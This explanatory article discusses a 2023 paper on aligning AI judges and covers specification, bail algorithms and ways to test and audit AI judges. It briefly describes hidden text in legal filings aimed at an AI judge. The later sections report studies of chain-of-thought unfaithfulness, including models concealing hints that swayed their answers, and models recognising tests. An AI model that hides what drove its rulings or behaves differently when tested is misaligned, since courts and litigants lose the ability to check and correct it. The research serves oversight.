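# Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence: Winter, Hollman and Manheim's Analysis of AI Judges

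## What the paper asks and where it came from

An AI judge is a computer system that does some or all of the work of deciding legal cases. Courts in several countries already use software to find precedents, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and draft rulings, and much of the scholarly debate about these tools concerns whether they discriminate. In *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) instead supposed that AI may one day judge as well as people do, and asked how anyone could make such a system reliably pursue its intended goals and values. AI safety researchers call this the problem of value alignment. Their main claim is that lawyers and philosophers should think about AI judges in those terms.

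The paper came out on 1 April 2023 in the *American Philosophical Quarterly* (volume 60, issue 2, pages 187–203), in a special issue on the legal trial. The guest editors, Ross, Egler and Bastian (2023), introduced it in *Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial* alongside papers on juries, corroborating evidence and sentencing. Winter, Hollman and Manheim ask how a legal system could get its goals and values, whichever ones it has settled on, into an AI judge so that courts could depend on the result. They leave aside what particular values require, and they do not argue that fairness or non-discrimination belongs in an AI judge. Another paper in the issue, by Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis, does examine a particular value, equal treatment, by asking whether algorithms that predict reoffending should have access to a defendant's race.

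Winter, Hollman and Manheim take two considerations from the AI safety literature that they think writers on AI judges have neglected. One is specification, which means stating what a system should do so that pursuing the stated goal yields what people wanted. The other is assurance, the means of checking what a system does and correcting it. They outline research directions on both and suggest that courts adopt mechanisms for each as their use of AI progresses, which would mean starting well before any machine is fit to replace a judge.

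The question of how to build values into an AI judge probably cannot be kept fully separate from the question of which values to build in. As Ross and colleagues summarise the argument, there is fair agreement about which values should guide a judiciary (procedural fairness, public trust in the courts, equal treatment under the law), but the existing literature does not resolve conflicts between them precisely enough to build a machine on. Anyone who specifies how a machine should weigh one value against another is taking a position on how much each matters, which is part of choosing values.

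### Advanced artificial judicial intelligence

In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, a book chapter published a year before the paper, first author Winter (2022) defined "advanced artificial judicial intelligence" (AAJI) as an AI system that matches or surpasses human decision-making in all domains relevant to judging. A society with such a system could choose to have cases decided without any human judge.

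This standard is high, but lower than two others that often come up in discussions of future AI. Artificial general intelligence, as Winter uses the term, would match or surpass people in all areas, not only judicial work. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest. An AAJI would only have to match a good human judge, and it could be incompetent at unrelated work such as surgery.

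It is debatable how much this definition narrows the target. Judges hear disputes about medicine, engineering, finance and family life, and they have to work out which witness is lying. The domains relevant to judging therefore cover much of what people think about, and a system that handled all of them might not be far from general intelligence. Still, the definition ties the discussion to a job that courts can describe, and the paper can make its argument without assuming anything about machines that outthink humanity.

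Some legal scholars doubt that a machine could do a judge's job. Rebecca Crootof, whom Winter quotes, holds that the judgement people value in common law courts is a distinctively human skill, because human judges are sensitive to changing social norms. Winter answers that if detecting norms is what matters, AI may have the advantage, because it can learn from large and varied data, while a judge picks up norms from a small circle of acquaintances and a narrow selection of news. This is a fair reply to the argument about detection, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that judges also help to make the norms.

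Whether an AI could be a judge also depends on what law is. Ronald Dworkin held that deciding a case involves moral reasoning, which even an advanced AI might not be able to do. Oliver Wendell Holmes took the law to be nothing more than a prophecy of what courts will do, and machines are good at prediction. Winter doesn't choose between the two. He argues that nobody can be sure which theory of law is correct, and that if an AI could take over the judiciary under some theories, that is reason enough to think about the consequences now.

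Winter cites the opposite advice from the judge and legal technologist Dory Reiling: "Don't spend time thinking about things that don't exist yet." Winter replies that it can be better to avoid meeting a predator than to try to run away once it is in front of you. An unlikely development can deserve attention if the stakes are large, and he was thinking mainly of the possible loss of judicial independence.

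Later developments have supported Winter's side of that exchange. He described AAJI as significantly beyond the state of the art, and he relied on a 2018 survey in which machine learning researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and gave it an even chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Chatbots were writing passable school essays years before 2026.

In a cross-cultural survey that Winter ran with Eric Martínez in 2021, legal academics put AI's current share of judicial decision-making at less than 10% and expected it, on average, to reach almost 30% in 25 years. Their views on the role of moral reasoning in judging made no significant difference to how much of the work they thought AI *should* do, and legal positivists (who hold, roughly, that what the law is does not depend on its moral merit) favoured only a marginally larger share than believers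 in natural law. These numbers deserve some caution because Winter cited the survey as a manuscript still in preparation, and it is unclear what the respondents were counting. Hardly any court in 2021 let software decide cases, so anyone who put the share at several per cent was presumably including tools that only advise.

### Alignment, specification, robustness and assurance

Winter, Hollman and Manheim borrowed machine-learning vocabulary that took shape over a few years at the AI company DeepMind. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test environments for artificial agents. In each one, the agent could observe its reward but not a second score, which measured whether it behaved as the researchers intended. They used the reward and the hidden score to sort safety problems into two kinds. If the two differed, the agent had the wrong goal, and they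 called this a problem of specification. If the two agreed but the agent still did badly, for example because conditions had changed since training, they called it a problem of robustness.

The next year's list also included assurance. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a first post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three headings in its introductory briefs. In those briefs, specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance whether human operators can analyse and understand it.

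An invented example shows how specification, robustness and assurance differ. Suppose a court wants a system that decides tenancy disputes correctly, and trains it to imitate past rulings that no higher court overturned. If many of those rulings survived only because the tenants could not afford to appeal, the system will do what its designers asked but not what they wanted, which is a failure of specification. If the designers chose the goal well, but the system rules wrongly because the legislature rewrites the rent statute or a landlord's lawyer hides text in a filing where only the system will read it, that is a failure of robustness. Assurance covers whatever would let the court discover and correct either failure, such as records of how the system reached its rulings, tests before it goes into use, and a way to switch it off.

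Specification and assurance are two of DeepMind's three headings, and the pair probably comes from that division. The third, robustness, does not appear in the paper's abstract or in the guest editors' summary. Winter and colleagues present their two considerations as illustrations of what the safety literature has to offer, and they invite researchers in law and philosophy to look for further lessons, so the omission does not imply that robustness is unimportant. It may matter more for courts than for most users of AI, because each side in a lawsuit pays professionals to find whatever will sway the judge, and if the judge is a program, they will study the program. Good assurance would catch some of the resulting failures, but often only after someone has lost a case.

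### The Legal Priorities Project

A paper that applies machine learning safety research to judges is a little unusual for a philosophy journal. The authors' institutional setting explains some of this. The Legal Priorities Project, which Winter and others launched at Harvard in 2019, counted the paper among its academic output for 2022. Its mission was legal research that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) and helps future generations flourish. It had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers that year, and its other projects ranged from biosecurity to the legal protection of people not yet born. People in that circle already knew the language of alignment and were used to writing about technologies that did not exist yet.

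The organisation has since become the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. Its members became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and dropped their other topics, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Winter directs LawAI and is also an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge. Its core team grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

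### What courts do with AI at the end of 2026

Writers on this subject, including Winter, commonly distinguish AI that supplements a judge from AI that replaces one. That distinction concerns who decides, whereas AAJI concerns the system's ability. A court could use a system as good as any human judge only for legal research, and another court could let a crude program rule on parking fines.

American federal judges use AI mostly for assistance. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, a figure *From Process to Evidence* (2026) also reports. Among the users, 30% most often used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents, while fewer than 5% used it to inform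 or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Policy is unsettled, with about 20% of judges formally prohibiting AI use, 17.6% discouraging it and 24.1% having no official policy, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). All of these shares are rough because the response rate was 22.3%, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

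Some state courts have gone further. Judges in Los Angeles have been trying out a program called Learned Hand, named after the American judge. Kralik, a retired judge of that court, dislikes the idea and describes the program in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026). A judge uploads the documents in a case, and the program maps the issues, sets out the arguments, identifies the disputed facts and drafts a tentative ruling. It can handle motions for summary judgment, which may end a case without a trial. The court requires judges to review and edit the drafts. Kralik reads California's constitution and its code of civil procedure as reserving judging for human beings, so he thinks the program could not lawfully do more than draft.

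Brazil and China have built AI into their courts on a larger scale. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, attribute Brazil's effort to the highest litigation rate in the world and a centralised judiciary with digital records. Brazilian courts are developing their own generative AI systems for core judicial work. The country's rules forbid some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others classed as high-risk. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served in the working group on regulating generative AI in the country's courts, so she knows the system well but is not independent of it. In China, software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, and some regions offer self-service mediation and what the article calls "robojudges".

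There is less evidence of machines that decide cases on their own. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, refers to the first automated adjudicators in numerous courts around the world. Winter reported in 2022 that Estonia was piloting an algorithm to decide small civil suits, but he relied on a 2019 story in *Wired*. The guest editors' remark that some legal systems use AI for such suits may be based on the same story.

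The same issue arises in private arbitration, where the parties take their dispute to a decision-maker outside the courts. Kralik says arbitrators are tempted to let publicly available AI programs draft their orders. ADR Services, the arbitration provider he works with, has responded with a policy that its arbitrators will not delegate findings of fact, legal conclusions, credibility judgements or the drafting of awards to AI.

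That policy bans drafting, which the Los Angeles court permits. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worries that reading a machine's tentative ruling could predispose judges to its result, and a judge who declined to be named feared that the draft would become an anchor they would have to resist. If they are right, a program can do much of the deciding while a human keeps the formal power to decide. Kralik recalls throwing out the work of human research attorneys when he thought it was bad. But judges can do that only after taking the time to form a view of the case, and the main argument for buying the program is that they are short of time.

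## Specification: stating what an AI judge should do

Any program that drafts or decides rulings has a goal, even if the court that bought it never discussed one. For example, if its developers rewarded it for drafts that judges signed without changes, its goal is roughly to write what judges will sign. Winter and colleagues leave the choice of goal open, so anyone who applies their framing to a court must first say what a judge is supposed to do, which lawyers have disagreed about for well over a century.

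### Three levels of specification

In their 2018 post for DeepMind's safety blog, Ortega and Maini also distinguished three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers wish for. The design specification is what they write down or train the system on. The revealed specification is the goal an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

For example, a judge deciding bail chooses whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a legislature wants to jail only people who would otherwise flee or hurt someone. That is the ideal specification. No database records who would have fled, so the engineers train their system on missed hearings and new arrests, which become the design specification. This already differs from what the legislature wanted, because some people miss a hearing when the bus is late, and the police sometimes arrest innocent people.

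The system's behaviour may then depart from the design. Suppose clerks at one courthouse filled in the "employer" box only for defendants who had lawyers, and those lawyers also reminded their clients to come to court. The system might learn to treat an empty box as a sign that a defendant is likely to miss court, and keep doing so at courthouses where the two are unrelated.

Better data and training can make an AI judge follow its design more closely, but they don't correct a badly chosen design. A very able AI judge could therefore still have the wrong goal, and the error might be harder to notice because its rulings would be fluent and consistent.

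### Three possible targets

In an invented case, a statute lets a landlord evict any tenant who pays the rent late three times in a year. One tenant ordered every payment on time, but her bank's computers failed three times and the money arrived late, so the landlord wants to evict her. An AI judge might aim to predict what a court would decide, to apply the statute as written, or to find the morally best interpretation of the law.

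Prediction is the easiest target to train for, because past rulings supply the answers. A developer who followed Holmes's view of law as prophecy would score the system by how often it predicted the ruling correctly. But the tenant's case may have no single answer. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, assembled 112,312 civil suits from US federal trial courts. They showed that courts assign cases to judges at random, but that judges' biographies and the citations in their early opinions help to predict the rulings. If the local judges disagree about bank failures, the system needs information about which judge will hear the tenant's case to predict the ruling accurately. Without it, the system's predictions will tend to match how most of the judges would rule, and it will learn any prejudice that most of them share.

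Holmes was also describing law from the outside, for someone who wants to know what courts will do to him. His theory describes well what a lawyer tells a client, but it doesn't help a judge decide a case, because when she asks what the court will decide, she is asking about her own decision. An AI that assists human judges could keep predicting their decisions, but if AI decided most cases, it would increasingly be predicting its own.

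Courts also change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) gives the example of American free speech law. In 1919 the Supreme Court let the government punish speech that created a "clear and present danger", and in 1969 it adopted a test of "imminent lawless action". A predictor trained only on rulings under the old test would have kept applying it.

A system that applied enacted rules as written would avoid copying judges' habits and would leave lawmaking to the legislature, but it would have difficulty where the language is unclear. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose view Caputo sets out at length, held that a general rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe where its words don't settle the matter. Most everyday uses of a rule fall in the core, but lawsuits tend to fall in the fringe because people seldom pay lawyers to argue about a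 clear case. For example, "pay" in a rule about rent could refer to when the tenant gives the payment order or when the money arrives.

More careful drafting would help only up to a point. Hart thought that lawmakers cannot foresee every situation and have not settled what they would want in the ones they fail to foresee. Courts have rules for interpreting statutes, but those rules also need interpreting. In fringe cases, then, a judge has to make what Hart called "a fresh choice between open alternatives". An AI judge instructed to apply the text would have to make that choice too, on whatever basis its training had happened to give it.

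Some evidence suggests that vague instructions can work fairly well. The AI company Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model evaluates its own answers against written principles. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers replaced a detailed list of principles with a single one, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular behaviours, and the researchers warned that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training text. That may be tolerable in a chatbot, but it is harder to accept in a court, where the tenant can fairly expect to know the rule before she breaks it.

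Dworkin's judge would look for the morally best interpretation. She first tests principles that might explain the earlier cases for "fit", discarding any that fail to match most of the important precedents or that express no idea of justice, and checking the rest against the community's wider law. She then picks the surviving principle that puts the law in its best moral light. In the eviction case, the surviving principles might be that tenants bear the risk of late payment and that nobody should lose a home through someone else's fault. If the second makes better moral sense of housing law as a whole, the judge lets the tenant stay.

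Caputo compares the stage of fit to the way a language model learns patterns from text, though he notes that the model applies no moral filter to the text. For the moral stage, designers have no agreed set of right answers to train a model on. Dworkin asked judges to weigh their own sense of justice against the political morality of their community. He conceded that this weighing is "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis," so designers would have to supply that instinct for an AI judge.

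Developers could try to take an AI judge's principles from the public. Anthropic once gathered principles from about a thousand people and trained a model on a list of 75, which overlapped by about half with the company's own. The participants fell into two groups that disagreed sharply, for example over whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the final list left out the smaller group's views. This would be a serious defect in a Dworkinian judge, because Dworkin held that majority opinion should count for less, and sometimes for nothing, when constitutional rights are at stake.

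### Choosing under jurisprudential uncertainty

Jurisprudential uncertainty (about which theory of law is correct) is more awkward for a designer than for a judge. A judge can go through a whole career without choosing a theory, because most cases come out the same way under all of them, but a designer training a system has to count some answers as right. If the designer counts the literal reading, on which payment means the arrival of the money, the tenant loses her home, whereas on Dworkin's reading she probably keeps it. The designer's choice determines how much weight the system gives to predictability, to the legislature's words and to fairness in the individual case.

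In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list the method of interpretation among the decisions designers must make if they want AI systems to follow the law. Their options include textualism, which keeps to the words of a rule, and purposivism, which reads the words in light of what the rule is for. They deliberately leave the dispute between theories of law unresolved. Their paper surveys a research field, so it doesn't have to settle the dispute, but a court that installs an AI judge does.

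The designer could instead give weight to both theories. Suppose she is 60% confident in the literal reading and 40% confident in Dworkin's (these numbers are invented). If the system follows only the likelier theory, it evicts the tenant. But the wording might favour the landlord only slightly, with a strength of 1, while the moral argument favours the tenant with a strength of 5. Multiplying each strength by the designer's confidence gives 0.6 for the landlord and 2 for the tenant, so the tenant stays. This method requires someone to choose the confidence levels, and it makes sense only if legal and moral reasons can be measured on the same scale, which nobody has agreed on.

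A more modest design would let the system decide only when every plausible theory gives the same answer, and send other cases to a human judge. That seems the most sensible response to the uncertainty, and it might resolve a large share of routine disputes. But it would not qualify as AAJI, which has to match human judges in hard cases too.

### Bail as a worked example

Bail looks like a better prospect for specification, because much of the decision turns on a prediction. One simple rule is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant fails (by fleeing or committing a crime, say), *F* the cost of that failure and *D* the cost of detention. The system detains the defendant when

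*p* × *F* > *D*

which is the same as detaining when *p* is greater than *D*/*F*. The table uses invented numbers for three defendants and holds the cost of detention at 10 units.

| Cost of failure (*F*) | Detain above | Defendant at 15% | Defendant at 30% | Defendant at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | Release | Release | Detain |
| 40 | 25% | Release | Detain | Detain |
| 100 | 10% | Detain | Detain | Detain |

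The predictions are the same in every row, so whether the court jails one person or three depends only on how bad a failure is compared with time in jail. The court can't determine that from data about defendants, however much it has.

A single figure for the harm of any failure is also too crude. Suppose a missed hearing counts as 10 units of harm and a violent crime as 500. One defendant has a 40% chance of missing a hearing and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime, for an expected harm of 4 + 5 = 9. Another has chances of 10% and 4%, for an expected harm of 1 + 20 = 21. If detention counts as 10 units, the system should release the first and detain the second. A program that predicted only whether a defendant would fail in some way would rank the first as the greater risk.

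Detention also harms some people more than others. A parent with a job loses more in jail than an unemployed person who lives alone, so at equal risk the rule may free the parent and jail the other, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. Some people would reject the rule altogether. They think the state shouldn't jail unconvicted people for what they might do, even when the calculation favors detention, so more accurate numbers would not fix the specification for them.

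The best-known evidence on bail algorithms comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Winter relied on heavily in his chapter on AI judges. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs included the defendant's record, the current charge and other facts available to the judge. The researchers tested the algorithm on more than 100,000 cases it had not learned from and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it.

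In the simulations, crime fell by 14.4% to 24.7% when the jailing rate was unchanged, and jailing fell by 18.5% to 41.9% when the crime rate was unchanged. In Winter's account, "crime" includes failures to appear in court as well as re-arrests. The researchers also tried objectives that took account of race. With the jailing rate unchanged and equal release rates required for all races, crime still fell by 23%. When they held crime at the level the judges had achieved, the algorithm jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics. Results from a national dataset were similar.

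Equal release rates therefore lower the maximum reduction in crime by at most 1.7 percentage points. A legislature that wanted equal rates could see roughly what it would give up. This is probably the study's most useful lesson for specification, since the choice between objectives would be much vaguer without the simulations.

The figures are still estimates, because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers inferred it, largely from similar defendants whom judges did release. If judges noticed signs of danger that weren't in the data, some of the jailed defendants were riskier than estimated, and the gains from releasing them would be smaller.

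The judges and the algorithm may also have been pursuing different goals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose reading Winter adopts, argued that judges give too much weight to the current charge, treating risky defendants as safe when the charge is minor and safe defendants as risky when it is serious. He concluded that the algorithm does better "along every dimension that matters", but anyone specifying what an AI judge should do has to decide which dimensions matter. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant on a grave charge may be misjudging the risk, or may be considering a frightened witness or public confidence in the courts. If the law allows judges to consider such things, part of their apparent error was a difference in aims.

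Re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime because it also depends on where the police are. If two people commit the same offence, the one who lives in a heavily policed district is more likely to appear in the data. Winter mentions the higher police presence in African American communities as a possible cause of unequal outcomes. Even an algorithm that predicted re-arrest perfectly would reproduce that inequality. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't fix this, because postcodes, schooling and credit ratings can carry the effects of earlier discrimination. Equal release rates would reduce inequality between groups, but the system might still choose the wrong people within each group. Missed hearings depend less on policing, but a record of them doesn't show whether the defendant fled or forgot.

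Winter thinks the study greatly strengthens the case for AI in the judiciary, but cautions that it concerned only bail. That caution deserves more weight than he gives it. Bail is close to the best case for a trained AI judge, because courts usually learn within months whether a released defendant came back. Most judicial decisions can't be checked this way. No later event will show whether the tenant really "paid" on time, so a system for deciding her case would have to learn from somebody's opinion about the right answer.

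### Using law to align AI

Winter and colleagues ask how to align an AI that applies the law. A body of research that has grown quickly since 2023 examines how law could help align AI systems in general. Some researchers have worked on both questions, including Winter, who co-authored *Law-Following AI* (2025). In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) counts it among the most notable earlier efforts in the field.

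Boeglin thinks scholars have focused too much on law as an umpire that penalises badly aligned AI, and too little on law as a coach. In his example, an assistant has to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the weekend of a famous car race. The best available room costs $1,000, and the assistant must decide whether to pay or look in the next town. He divides alignment into four problems: keeping the system under control, settling whose goals it serves, working out those goals from people's words and actions, and giving it ethical limits. Lawyers have long dealt with each of these. Contract law, for instance, has default terms and methods of interpretation for cases where people did not say exactly what they wanted.

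Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to use law. Designers can make AI systems comply with legal rules, borrow methods of legal interpretation to guide the systems' reasoning, or copy legal structures such as the duties that an agent owes to the person it acts for. Kolt and colleagues treat AI in judicial decision-making as a related but separate subject, because skill at legal tasks is different from obedience to law. The distinction is sound, since a system could draft excellent judgments and still break the law during another task, such as booking a hotel.

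Of these proposals, Caputo's is the most useful for specifying an AI judge. He recommends stating principles and then fixing their meaning with decided cases. Researchers at the University of Washington, with whom he later began to collaborate, had begun collecting such cases. They took legal questions from an online forum and existing case studies, and asked legal experts which facts mattered in each. A language model then produced variations, for example by changing a person's age, and members of the public judged how well an AI responded. Caputo would have the public choose the principles too, and then decide test cases to show what those principles meant. When he wrote, nobody had yet used the case collection to train a language model.

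A legislature could do something similar for an AI judge by enacting a statute with a set of worked examples, one of which might deal with a tenant whose bank failed. People who disagreed about the theory of law could still agree on many of the examples. Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements", and he thinks much of law rests on them. Examples won't remove the need for theory, however, because any new case resembles an old one in countless ways and something has to determine which resemblances count. For example, the AI judge might have to decide whether a tenant whose employer paid her late is like the tenant whose bank failed. Sunstein accepts that analogy alone can't answer such questions.

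Other parts of the research apply poorly to AI judges. Boeglin's hotel assistant should serve its user, so the law of agency, which governs employees and others who act on someone's behalf, is a natural model for it. A judge has no client, and an AI judge should not take instructions about a case from the ministry that funds it.

Kolt and colleagues also base much of their argument on the legitimacy of the institutions that make law. An AI judge would become one of those institutions wherever its rulings counted as precedent. If developers then trained other AI systems to follow that precedent, a mistake in the judge's specification could spread to systems unrelated to courts.

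## Assurance: checking and correcting an AI judge

However carefully designers choose an AI judge's goal, the system may have faults they did not foresee, so a court needs ways to find and fix them. Winter and colleagues advise building up assurance as courts use more AI. A practical reason to do so is that, while human judges still decide most cases, a court can compare the AI judge's decisions with theirs and return to human judges if the system fails.

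According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind's researchers divided assurance into monitoring (inspecting a system to analyse and predict its behaviour) and enforcement (controlling it). In a court, monitoring would include testing the system before use, examining how it reaches decisions and reviewing its rulings afterwards. Enforcement would include the power to override a ruling or withdraw the system.

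Engineers who work on aircraft and railways set a stricter standard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as justifying a claim that a system will cause certain harms never or very rarely, for example no more than once in a million uses. To meet that standard, a court would have to say which errors it meant to limit, how many it would tolerate and why anyone should believe that the true number was lower. Trying out a program and liking the results would not be enough. No court makes such a claim about its human judges, so an AI judge could fall well short of the engineers' standard and still be better understood than the human judges it replaced.

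### Testing before use

Testers can have an AI judge decide a thousand practice cases in an afternoon before it hears real ones, a test that governments don't give human judges, who are appointed based on their careers. Testers can also change one fact in a case and run it again to see whether that fact affects the ruling.

Researchers have occasionally done something similar with human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had expected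 the precedent to matter more. With only about 15 judges per defendant, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students. The researchers then tried and failed to make the model decide more like the judges. According to Tech.co's *Study*, they gave it the theory that judges respond to more than legal rules, and even explicitly told it to treat sympathetic defendants differently.

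Posner described a second experiment in an April 2026 lecture. Participants decided which state's law governed a claim about a car accident, some by applying a fixed rule and others by applying a more flexible standard. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, but they accepted that a judge applying a flexible standard may depart from the obvious reading on purpose.

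Whether the models passed these tests therefore depends on what the court wants. GPT-4o was hard to sway, which should please a court that wants enacted rules applied as written but worry one that wants Dworkin's kind of judge. Posner shares that worry, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. Both experiments also supplied the facts and posed a narrow legal issue, so they provide little evidence of how a model would handle two witnesses who contradict each other.

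Wills tested whether the order of evidence affected GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in simplified criminal cases, because earlier research had found that it influences even professional judges. The method is more useful to courts than either result. A court could use it to vary anything that should make no difference, such as a party's name or the length of a filing.

Such tests find only the faults that someone thought to look for. The results apply only to the version tested, so the court has to repeat the tests if the supplier replaces the model. Recent models also often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they would behave in court. One partial remedy is to run the system on real cases while human judges decide them, without letting its rulings take effect.

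### Whether stated reasons show what drove a ruling

Courts rely on written reasons more than on tests to check human judges. Katz and Zamir (2025) explain in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that having to write reasons is supposed to make judges deliberate and keep them closer to the law. Many decisions, however, come with few reasons or none. An AI judge could explain every ruling with almost no extra work, but the explanation might not reflect what produced the ruling.

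Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

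*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed their answers, the models mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with its user. A landlord's lawyer could give an AI judge a similar hint by writing in a filing that every sensible judge has ruled for landlords.

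Young also searched for keywords that showed a model had taken account of the hint. These keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the working text but only 28.6% of the final answers. A published judgment would correspond to the final answer, so a court should keep the working text on file, even if the parties do not normally see it.

These percentages are approximate. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The cases were also exam questions with planted hints, not lawsuits. Still, even the best model in Young's study failed to mention the hint about one time in ten. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using them.

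An AI judge's stated reasoning may be a more reliable guide to how it reached its decision in hard cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to reach the answer. If the same holds for legal work, a judge's explanation of its decision in a routine eviction case would reveal less about how it reached that decision than its explanation in a complicated one.

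A court could check in individual cases whether an AI judge's written reasoning affects its ruling. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests that Lanham and colleagues developed, none of which can be done on a human judge. In the case of the tenant whose bank failed, the court's technicians could ask for a ruling without any reasoning, or replace the reasoning with filler. If the ruling stayed the same, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. They could also insert a mistake, such as a false payment date, which should change the ruling if the date mattered. Or they could reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should not change the ruling.

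### Transparency of procedures and transparency of options

Winter argued in 2022 that human decision-making is also a black box, and that critics of opaque AI expect too much of human explanations. The reasons a judge gives don't necessarily reveal the mental process behind a ruling, and may be rationalisations of motives that the judge doesn't recognise. Many laypeople can't follow a judgment, and some may wrongly think they have understood it.

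Spamann and Klöhn's experiment supports him. The defendant's characteristics had a large effect on the judges' decisions, but the judges never mentioned them in their written reasons. They discussed the precedent instead, which had no detectable effect. A researcher who found the same pattern in a language model would call its reasoning unfaithful.

Stated reasons are useful even when they don't describe what caused the ruling. An appeals court asks whether a judge's reasons justify the ruling, and it could ask the same about a machine's. The bigger difference between human and AI judges may be how much writing an opinion restrains them. Human judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" and change their minds. A language model can produce a fluent opinion for either side, so having to write one may restrain it less. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can sound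 like a judge but disputes that this makes it able to judge. A court could have the system also write an opinion for the opposite ruling, and send the case to a human if both were equally convincing.

Winter's more original argument distinguishes transparency of procedures, or being able to see how a decision was reached, from transparency of options, or being able to see which alternatives were available and what trade-offs each involved. He reasoned that citizens need relevant information to judge public institutions, including the options those institutions rejected. Simulations like those in Kleinberg's bail study can show voters how many more people a stricter policy would jail and how much crime it would prevent. Analysts can produce these figures by measuring a system's actual and simulated effects, even if nobody understands its inner workings.

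Winter acknowledged that secrecy about procedures does harm. Courts in more than 20 US jurisdictions use a program called COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions, but it is a trade secret, so defendants cannot properly challenge its design. He still thought transparency of options might matter more to a democracy.

The obvious objection is that a court owes reasons to the person in front of it. The tenant wants to know whether the court took account of her bank's failure, because that determines whether she has grounds for appeal. A chart of eviction rates under different policies would not help her. Winter's account of what citizens need to take part in politics is persuasive for voters, but a litigant is entitled to the reasons for the decision in her own case.

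Courts can also have one kind of transparency without giving up the other. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated alternative bail policies from the records of human judges, so a legislature could see its options without installing an AI judge. Options are harder to measure outside areas like bail. For example, it would be hard to quantify the consequences of reading "pay" one way or the other.

### Reviewing rulings in use

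Courts publish many of their judgments, so lawyers and journalists can criticise them, and the losing side can often appeal. Appeals are a kind of audit in which the losing side chooses which cases are checked. This directs attention to cases where someone thinks the judge went wrong, but it misses cases where the loser cannot afford to appeal or does not realise that they have grounds.

A court could add its own audit by having experienced judges reread a random sample of the AI's rulings. Suppose a fault affects 1 ruling in 10,000. The chance that any one randomly chosen ruling is free of it is 0.9999, so the chance that a sample of 1,000 misses it completely is

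0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90

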